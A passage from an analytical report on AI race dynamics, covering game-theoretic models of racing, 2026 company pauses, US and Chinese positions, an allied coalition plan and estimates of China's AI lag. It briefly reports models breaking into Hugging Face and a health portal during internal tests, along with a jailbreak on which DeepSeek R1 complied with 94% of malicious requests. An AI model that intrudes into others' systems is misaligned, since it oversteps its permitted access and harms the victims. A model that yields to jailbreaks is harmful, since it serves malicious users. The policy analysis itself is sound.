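The chance of catastrophe from a lone racer, p, is 10% in both of the last two situations, so the difference comes from how much danger a second racer adds. If the two states' accidents were independent, q would be 19%, and care would be each state's best choice regardless of what the other did. A q of 12% means that their risks overlap heavily, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty methods. A state may then feel that its own restraint makes little difference, since a disaster that would happen if both raced would probably happen even if only the other did.

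Fear of losing can also make separate caution insufficient where it would otherwise be enough. The game gives a careful state 0 when its rival races successfully, which is a mild defeat. If the state instead expected to lose more than about 67, because the winner would dominate it, it would rather race than be the only careful one, even with p at 10% and q at 20%. That threshold is less than 7% of the loss from a catastrophe. A state can therefore believe that racing is extremely dangerous and still need reassurance about its rival before it will slow down.

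States act on the risks they perceive, which may be wrong and may differ between states. Suppose one government puts the risks at 2% and 4%, while the other puts them at 10% and 12%. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer that both take care, but it sees that its rival will race, so it races too. If the more worried government is right, each has an expected payoff of −76. Good evidence about the danger could therefore partly substitute for a treaty, if both governments believed it.

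Uncertainty about the danger can undermine cooperation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to experiments modelled on climate change, in which people must together contribute enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they don't know where the threshold is or what will happen beyond it, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. They doubt that others will contribute, so contributing seems pointless to them. Nobody knows where the thresholds for AI catastrophes are. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers and governments would record in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies, and thinks this transparency might help a great deal even without binding commitments. That is plausible for parties that only need reassurance, but a registry would do little to stop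 a party that wanted to race anyway.

### The argument against racing to AGI

Some philosophers think a self-interested state should choose restraint, even if it would probably win the race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing as developing frontier AI mainly to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. They find four assumptions behind the case for racing: that someone can build AGI soon, that it would give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage* (enough power to dominate the world), that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be.

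On those assumptions, they model the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then change the numbers one argument at a time, and warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

Their first change lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. They list several dangers: an AI with the wrong goals might take over, whoever controls the AI might misuse it, a state that fears defeat might start a preventive war, a series of shocks might break down institutions, and power might pass gradually to machines. Solving the technical problem of giving AI the right goals would directly address only the first. The others need laws, diplomacy and changes in institutions, which governments can't speed up at will. Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals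 a dangerous ability helps only if the developer can stop, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

Next, they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring dominance. A slightly better AI might give little military advantage. Rivals could steal the model's weights, copy its abilities or attack the data centres that run it. AI that rapidly improved itself might give its developer a much larger lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would also make the developer more likely to lose control of the system.

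They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at this stage, but it is still weakly dominant. Against a careful rival, racing and restraint now both have a payoff of 3. Against a racing rival, racing has a payoff of 1 and restraint has a payoff of 0. So a state with even a slight doubt about its rival should still race. The argument depends on their last change, which raises the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers. Only this change turns the game into a stag hunt, in which restraint is the better choice for a state that trusts its rival enough. But they say that the likelihood of the necessary cooperation is outside the paper's scope, so anyone who doubts that it is available can reject the conclusion while accepting nearly everything else.

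The most serious objection is that if a rival is going to race whatever happens, most of the danger already exists, and racing too might at least prevent defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't take a position on what a state should do if it were certain its rival would race. They answer that no such certainty exists and that a state's own choice affects its rival's, so a government that races because it expects a race may cause one. This is a good reason to test a rival's intentions before giving up on cooperation, but it is less useful to a government that has already tested them and been disappointed.

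Supporters of racing can also argue that safety research needs the most advanced models, both to study and to use as research assistants. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this, but reply that researchers still need time with each generation and that models can't do the work of governments. Their reply seems right about treaties and laws, but for technical research, nobody knows whether researchers would learn more from another year with today's models than from a month with next year's.

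For states that can't trust each other, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a form of deterrence proposed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came too close to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. In the two-state game, this threat would penalize racing. It might give states more time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure that it is wise. If data centres became well protected against hackers, missile strikes might be the only threat left, and a mistake about what a rival was training could start a war.

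Some of their evidence is already old. In 2025 they argued that there was no real race yet, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers were still moving between countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. Chinese companies still publish strong open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. But by then officials were talking as though the race had begun, and they had warned in the paper that such talk can change what rivals think they have to do.

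### How companies and governments behaved in 2026

The behavior of AI companies in 2026 provides a first, rough test of the theory. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after security breaches that they disclosed in July, then largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. OpenAI paused again in September, halting training and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. It later said that this had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

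Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment with human intentions. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to a particular incident (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

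No competitor had promised to do the same, so these pauses look like cases where caution was the best choice whatever rivals did. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's network has reason to pause, since another breach would hurt it either way. Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence because no accident forced it. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and development continued around them. In early December, thezvi's *AI #197* named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. The pauses show that companies will accept a short delay alone, but not that they would give up the lead.

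The same companies made larger steps conditional on what other developers do. Altman told employees in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It proposed shared limits on AI capability, which developers could pass only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) notes that one purpose of the standards is to avoid putting cautious laboratories at a disadvantage. Mengesha points out that Anthropic has said it can lower required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. Both companies describe a stag hunt, in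 which each would be careful if it could count on the others to be careful too.

Their employees had asked for something similar in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The letter warned that AI could start to advance faster than people can understand or control it, and urged the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Center for American Progress notes that the signatories did not define the means, so the letter shows that many insiders see a serious risk and want joint action, but not what they would agree to. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will discover how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

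OpenAI plans to publish its progress on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it regards as the best available basis for shared limits. Its rivals will then know more about how capable its systems are. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that could make a close race more dangerous by showing everyone how close it is. But they also warned that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Shared limits would also be hard to operate without some common measure. Publication seems worth the risk if shared limits follow, but is harder to defend otherwise.

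Governments were much less willing to slow down. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with Beijing, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he thinks racing is the better choice whatever China does, only enforcement would change American policy, but if he would accept a pause that China joined, Washington mainly needs reassurance. The Center for American Progress also finds his position ambiguous, and suggests that Chinese cooperation might or might not change his calculation.

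Bessent's other statements show how much he fears losing. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At the September event he said that if China won, there would be "no day after tomorrow" and nothing else would matter (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Someone who believes that will race a rival who is racing, even if he also thinks racing is very dangerous. The remarks don't show that he dismisses the danger, and he told Congress that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate", taking both innovation and security into account (Yeni Şafak, *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*).

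Trump, by contrast, did dismiss it. He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a call that America must beat China and that talk of AI taking over was a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. If he believes that, he puts the risk of racing near zero. A leader with that belief would race in the two-state game even against a careful rival, whatever assurances Beijing gave.

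Beijing also rejected a slowdown. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for one, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's proposals an attempt to hold China back, which Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* also reports. That suspicion had some basis, because Amodei wanted to keep strict controls on chip exports to China while American companies slowed down.

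Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China would never let any country dominate AI and was pushing for leadership itself for that reason. This reason for racing closely resembles Bessent's, and NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes both men. Gao doesn't speak for the government, but if officials on each side think as he and Bessent do, each country's effort to avoid defeat gives the other a reason to hurry.

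China refused to slow down but still took precautions. Its cyberspace regulator issued an updated safety framework in the same period, which called for monitoring whether AI might advance beyond people's ability to control it, according to Mint. Vesti.bg reports that Beijing treats regulation at home and competition abroad as separate matters and doesn't accept outside limits on development. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in December Chinese AI experts similarly rejected the American executives' calls but wanted safety measures and international cooperation to continue alongside innovation.

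The two governments may also disagree about where the danger comes from. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably worries less about Chinese laboratories, which it believes it has under control, than about an American one rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If that guess is right, Beijing could take the risk of catastrophe seriously and still see little reason to slow down its own companies. Before the September talks, Chinese state television called for distinguishing a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. Without some agreement on where that line falls, each government can take the other's safety warnings as an attempt to win the competition.

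## How a coalition of allied states would manage the risk

If Washington and Beijing can't agree on where the danger comes from, allied governments might try to contain it without waiting for Beijing. The most detailed plan for doing so comes from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, proposes a coalition of democracies in which each government keeps full authority over its own affairs. Anthropic had made its own case for an allied lead a month earlier. Together they describe a chain of five steps:

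1. Members share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another.
2. They deny both to rivals.
3. They apply common safety tests to frontier models.
4. Access and other benefits attract new members.
5. Countries still outside adapt to the coalition's rules.

A failure at one step weakens the rest. If rivals get the chips anyway, they can build dangerous models no matter how carefully the members test their own. If the members skip the tests, their lead does not make their models any safer.

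Amodei also wants members to use AI to defend one another, through cyberdefences, drones and shared intelligence, and to help one another through any loss of jobs. This goes well beyond regulation and would make the coalition something like a military alliance.

### Why its advocates want democracies ahead

One of Anthropic's reasons is that a close race between American and Chinese developers undermines safety. Companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing, much as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

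Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers have been less careful than American ones. It says only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528 model by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body. When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The model dates from 2025, so the figures may not describe current Chinese systems. If the difference persists, it is a reason to keep Chinese developers behind and an equally strong reason to want Beijing to regulate them, which a coalition cannot do.

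Anthropic's other reason is that authoritarian leadership in AI would itself be a disaster. Rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they could go. Powerful AI might do that work instead. It could also give a country a large military advantage. Amodei suggests that an army three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Because AI speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, a lead in AI could also become a lead in other technologies. A regime with these advantages could make its rule permanent at home and impose its will abroad.

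A few people would still be in control in such a world, so this risk differs from losing control to a machine. Cooperation can also do less to prevent it. Beijing has a reason to help prevent an epidemic or a runaway AI system because it would suffer too, but it has no similar reason to prevent its own success. Someone who fears Chinese dominance above all will therefore see little use in agreeing on safety tests with China.

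The argument for an allied lead is stronger when the threat is conquest than when it is repression. A government can watch its own citizens with a model a year or two out of date, and Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already uses facial recognition and other AI for this in Xinjiang. An allied lead might protect Taiwan or Japan without helping anyone in Xinjiang. The claim that AI could make a dictatorship permanent is also a forecast, with no precedent to test it against.

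Amodei himself warns that AI could also help officials or companies seize power in a democracy, for instance with automated weapons that obey unlawful orders. He wants coalition members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Without that condition, an allied lead would protect people only from foreign governments.

### What each step needs in order to work

Chip companies want to sell to new members, but each new member adds data centres and distributors for enforcement officers to watch. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law at the time covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Chips also leak from founding members. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker,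 and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Denial has the same weakest-link problem as DNA screening. If one country keeps selling an essential machine, the others lose sales without gaining security. So all the essential suppliers have to take part, and keep taking part even when it costs them money. This is why Amodei wants allied governments to coordinate their controls.

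Some of that coordination is under way. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains and promised to help enforce one another's rules on sensitive technology. According to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026), the US Commerce Department issued a rule the same day against Chinese companies using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres. The rule addresses the gap Anthropic had complained about in May, but it is too new to show more than Washington's intent. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, were not among the ten signatories. The American official in charge expected the Netherlands to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

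Even perfect control of chip sales would not be enough if China could make its own chips or copy American models by distillation. The chip shortage also has to keep Chinese models below the dangerous level, which is harder than keeping them behind American ones, because a laboratory two years behind the frontier can still build a dangerous system two years after the leader did.

Amodei's example for common tests is aviation, where regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Independent specialists would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly. Member states would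 make their rules compatible so that companies did not face different rules in each country. Their police and intelligence agencies would work together against misuse.

This step depends mostly on the US government, because the leading allied developers are American. Britain or Japan can refuse a model at home but can't stop an American company from training it. The tests also have to detect the danger and happen early enough. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal during internal tests, so a check before public release would have come too late. Amodei's security and reporting rules might have helped more than his release test.

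New members will join only if the coalition's offer is better than the alternatives. Amodei mentions trade, shared lessons about innovation, and common medical rules that would get AI-designed drugs to patients sooner. Anthropic worries that China can compete with such an offer. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough, and customers can run the models on their own premises. The coalition could respond by lowering its entry requirements, but membership would mean less. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, signed the San Francisco declaration.

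The last step is the least certain. In Anthropic's better scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China doesn't reach similar abilities until 2029 or 2030. Democracies write the rules in the meantime, and the United States gains leverage over Beijing. A country that imports most of its AI might well accept those rules to keep buying, but China has its own developers and a huge home market. Amodei also says that if the whole world doesn't join, the coalition should "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. If Beijing expects containment whatever it does, it gains little by complying. The coalition could manage without Chinese compliance if denial worked completely, but so far it has worked only partly. If that continues, the plan depends on Chinese developers becoming more careful, though it gives them little reason to do so.

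### Who gains from the plan

Anthropic wants the US government to restrict Chinese laboratories' access to chips, punish distillation of American models and promote American AI abroad. All three policies would help Anthropic against its competitors.

Yao Xu and Guo Borui, two scholars at a Chinese university, go further in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They argue that warnings of catastrophe advertise Anthropic's skill at safety to investors before a possible public offering. They say mandatory testing would cost Anthropic little, because it already pays for such tests, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also see a political motive, because Anthropic had quarrelled with the Trump administration and a plan for American-led democracies to restrict China might repair the relationship. As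 evidence, they note that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States, although such weapons are also dangerous elsewhere.

Yao and Guo's evidence about motive is circumstantial, and a company can profit from a policy that is also right. Some of their criticisms are weaker than others. The tests would apply only above a threshold of compute, which would spare most universities and small companies if governments set it high enough. Amodei argues for treating foreign defence differently because a country such as Ukraine may need autonomous weapons against an invader, and he wants accountability rules for those weapons too. He also wants governments to have the power to block his own company's products. Yao and Guo have an interest as well, since they work at a public university in a country the plan would exclude.

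Still, the critique is a good reason not to rely on Anthropic alone for claims about how well chip controls work or how careless Chinese laboratories are.

People outside the industry support parts of the plan. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the loophole on remote use of chips, although the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Three successive administrations have kept controls on chip sales to China. The National (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, wants the United States to share its best models with Europe, arguing that the two economies already depend on each other's technology. But Washington has done most for denial and least for binding tests, while many Europeans mainly want access. Support for all five steps is much harder to find outside Anthropic.

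### Ryan's objections

Ryan, a former United Nations official, accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models. But he thinks the international half of Amodei's plan lacks the reach, means of verification and legitimacy to manage a global danger.

He argues that a danger to everyone needs rules that cover everyone. The best reply is that chip controls let the coalition influence countries that never agreed to its rules. But that influence depends on how well the controls work, and it doesn't extend to models that Chinese companies have already trained or published.

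Ryan argues that inspectors need to see the places where the danger is, and those may be in countries the coalition doesn't trust. A coalition can answer that it has no Chinese promise to verify because it isn't relying on one. It still needs to know where the chips went, which it can partly learn from sales records and intelligence. It also needs to know how close Chinese developers are to a dangerous model, which may be hard to judge from outside. Ryan concedes that broad agreements have struggled with verification too. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft text on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of negotiation. He concludes that governments should start work on verification early, though a coalition advocate could just as reasonably conclude that governments shouldn't depend on it.

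Ryan's strongest objection concerns legitimacy. Countries are more willing to follow rules they helped to write, and Amodei mentions developing countries only as places that might receive AI's benefits. Yet their hospitals have little spare capacity for an epidemic, and their networks are often badly defended. Ryan would give the most exposed countries a central role in setting standards. He adds that democracies weaken their claim to write the rules when they shut others out.

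One proposal for managing AI risk is modelled on nuclear arms control, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, included rivals as well as allies. The treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons, and many other countries agreed to go without them in return for security and access to civilian technology. Amodei proposes a similar bargain for AI. But the five nuclear states included both the United States and its main rival, the Soviet Union, while a coalition without China would leave out the main rival in AI.

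Including more countries can also weaken an agreement. In February 2026 dozens of countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in New Delhi calling for secure and trustworthy AI. Critics found it too generic to protect anyone, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). A smaller group of allies might agree on something stricter, and their record gives some idea of whether they would.

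### What allied institutions have done

Four existing bodies cover parts of the design:

| Body | Members | Task | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Methods for testing AI | None |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | The G7 countries and the EU, with a wider group of supporters | Principles and a code of conduct for developers | Voluntary |
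| Council of Europe convention on AI | European and other countries that ratify it | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on countries that ratify it, once it is in force |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026, led by the US | Securing supplies of chips, minerals and energy | Non-binding |

The testing network comes closest to the common tests that Amodei wants. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the name and made Britain the coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). In 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance for outside testers, which Britain's AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance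 explains how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities so that tests don't underestimate them.

The network's members have run tests together, including one led by Singapore, Japan and Britain on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The United States is not among the participants named in the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Shared testing methods are useful groundwork, because two governments can't act on each other's results if their methods differ. But the network has no power over releases and hasn't set a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

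In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima process and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies can now report publicly on how they apply the code, but they write the reports themselves. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), from the June summit in Evian, France, has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers to study the risks and cyber experts to share more information, but they set no common test and no rule for developers.

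The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. The convention is the most binding of the four, but it has the least to do with catastrophic risks. It does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security.

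Pax Silica has grown fastest, from seven founding countries to 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. The San Francisco declaration was a Pax Silica project. Its signatories plan five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, supply chain security hubs, and AI security and resilience. They define sensitive technology as anything that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military, intelligence or economic advantage. The declaration doesn't name China, but China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings" the next day.

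Pax Silica's members are working on sharing and denial, but they have moved away from Amodei's design on testing. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory policy* (2026) reports that 35 countries had signed a separate Pax Silica statement on AI by August, which commits them to growth-friendly policies over strict regulation. The most active allied institution is therefore building the lead without the safety rules that are supposed to justify it.

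### When the allies disagree

The United States and its allies had already disagreed over regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, including China, backed a statement on open and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, while the British government cited its national interest, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. France and Germany were closer to China's position than to that of the United States, at least on paper.

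A more serious break came on 12 June 2026, which Yao and Guo say was the day after Amodei published his essay. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

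According to Anthropic, officials gave no details in the letter but feared that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Amodei's essay had already asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. Outsiders have only the company's description of the evidence, so they can't tell whether the alarm was justified.

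The American order, made in the name of security, cut off close allies along with everyone else. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* cites reports that it reached Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It also reportedly interrupted the work of AISI, an allied safety tester that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

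*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that politicians in several countries took this as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for their AI. Interest grew in *sovereign AI*, systems that a country controls itself. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the administration had wrecked its own plan to export American AI. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that the leaders met three days after the order and discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the best American models. They left the proposal out of their joint statement.

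Commerce partly relented later that month and let selected organisations use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the restrictions, it lifted them all. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed in return.

The episode damaged the fourth step of the chain, since a country has less reason to join if its supplier can cut it off overnight. Countries still joined. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while the order was still in force (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and Britain and Australia signed in San Francisco five months later. Allies may resent their dependence and still think the American offer is the best one available. A coalition with agreed rules on access might prevent sudden cutoffs, but only if Washington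 accepted limits on its own export powers.

### Coalitions without Washington

Some governments and researchers are preparing for a less reliable America. In November 2025 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at several European institutions published a blueprint for mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. Bengio and his colleagues warned that countries without their own frontier models or chips would have to choose between "dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025), two of whose officials signed the blueprint. No such group of countries has yet built a frontier model.

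On a smaller scale, President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan agreed in April 2026 to deepen cooperation on the safety and security risks of AI models. They also backed research ties, more resilient supply chains and a wider choice of AI systems, especially in more languages, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Macron supported Takaichi's hope of hosting an AI summit in Japan.

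On 9 November, Macron brought governments and companies together for the Paris Call on AI safety. The seven companies that took part included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut their models down, and the participants backed independent tests, including for misuse and loss of control. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call has no means of enforcement. Takaichi also stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, which suggests that even willing partners may resist a single set of tests.

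Middle powers have some leverage. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have companies that the chip industry depends on, so their governments could ask for guaranteed access to American models in return for enforcing American controls. Building a rival frontier model would be much harder, because they would still need American chips and a great deal of money. It could also add to the danger, since in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a contest between five teams is riskier than one between two. A middle-power laboratory would therefore make the world safer only if it were unusually careful or joined forces with an existing developer instead of competing with it.

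## How long the allied lead lasts and what it protects against

Every version of the coalition plan, whether or not it includes a middle-power laboratory, assumes that Chinese developers will stay far enough behind for long enough. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In May 2026 it estimated the existing lead at "at least several months".

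### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure China's lag in AI by counting the months between the release of a Chinese model and that of the earliest American model that did about as well on the same tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

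In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by only four months since January. The comparison included models from any country, so it did not measure China's lag. Google and OpenAI have published the weights of some of their models, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, open-weight models might fall further behind while China's position stayed the same. If an American company published its best model, the open-weight lag would disappear immediately, and so would much of China's lag, because Chinese companies could use the model too.

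The national lag matters most for judging what Beijing can do, while the open-weight lag matters most for judging what criminals anywhere can do. In spring 2026 the two lags were hard to tell apart, because the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch's table, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, was also open-weight.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in hacking skills. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks, including one where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert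 roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it.

AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, unlike well-protected real ones.

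The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag, putting DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models on nine tests in five fields. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to much newer American ones, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Two of CAISI's tests used questions that developers could not have trained on, which may explain part of the disagreement.

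CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates why unpublished tests matter. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, about the same as the American model Claude Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that outside companies hosting Chinese models may run them badly, which would make the gap look bigger than it is.

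A small American lead in scores can still take China many months to make up. In March, Anthropic's best model was just 2.7% ahead, a gap that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called "effectively closed", as Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports. A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability when the leader has just jumped ahead. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched an American model released only 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best American model scored 60 on the same index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

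Epoch AI's figures have the same problem. The four-month lag it reported in May corresponded to a gap of eight points. But Epoch also says the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points takes nearly seven months.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
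| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months in general, 4 on cyber |

The newest estimates are towards the upper end. In October 2026 Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In late November Ahmed (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Testers disagree on the trend. The Decoder notes that CAISI saw the gap widening in May, while the independent firm Artificial Analysis saw it holding fairly steady. Of all these estimates, only the largest gap in Epoch's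 historical series reaches Anthropic's range.

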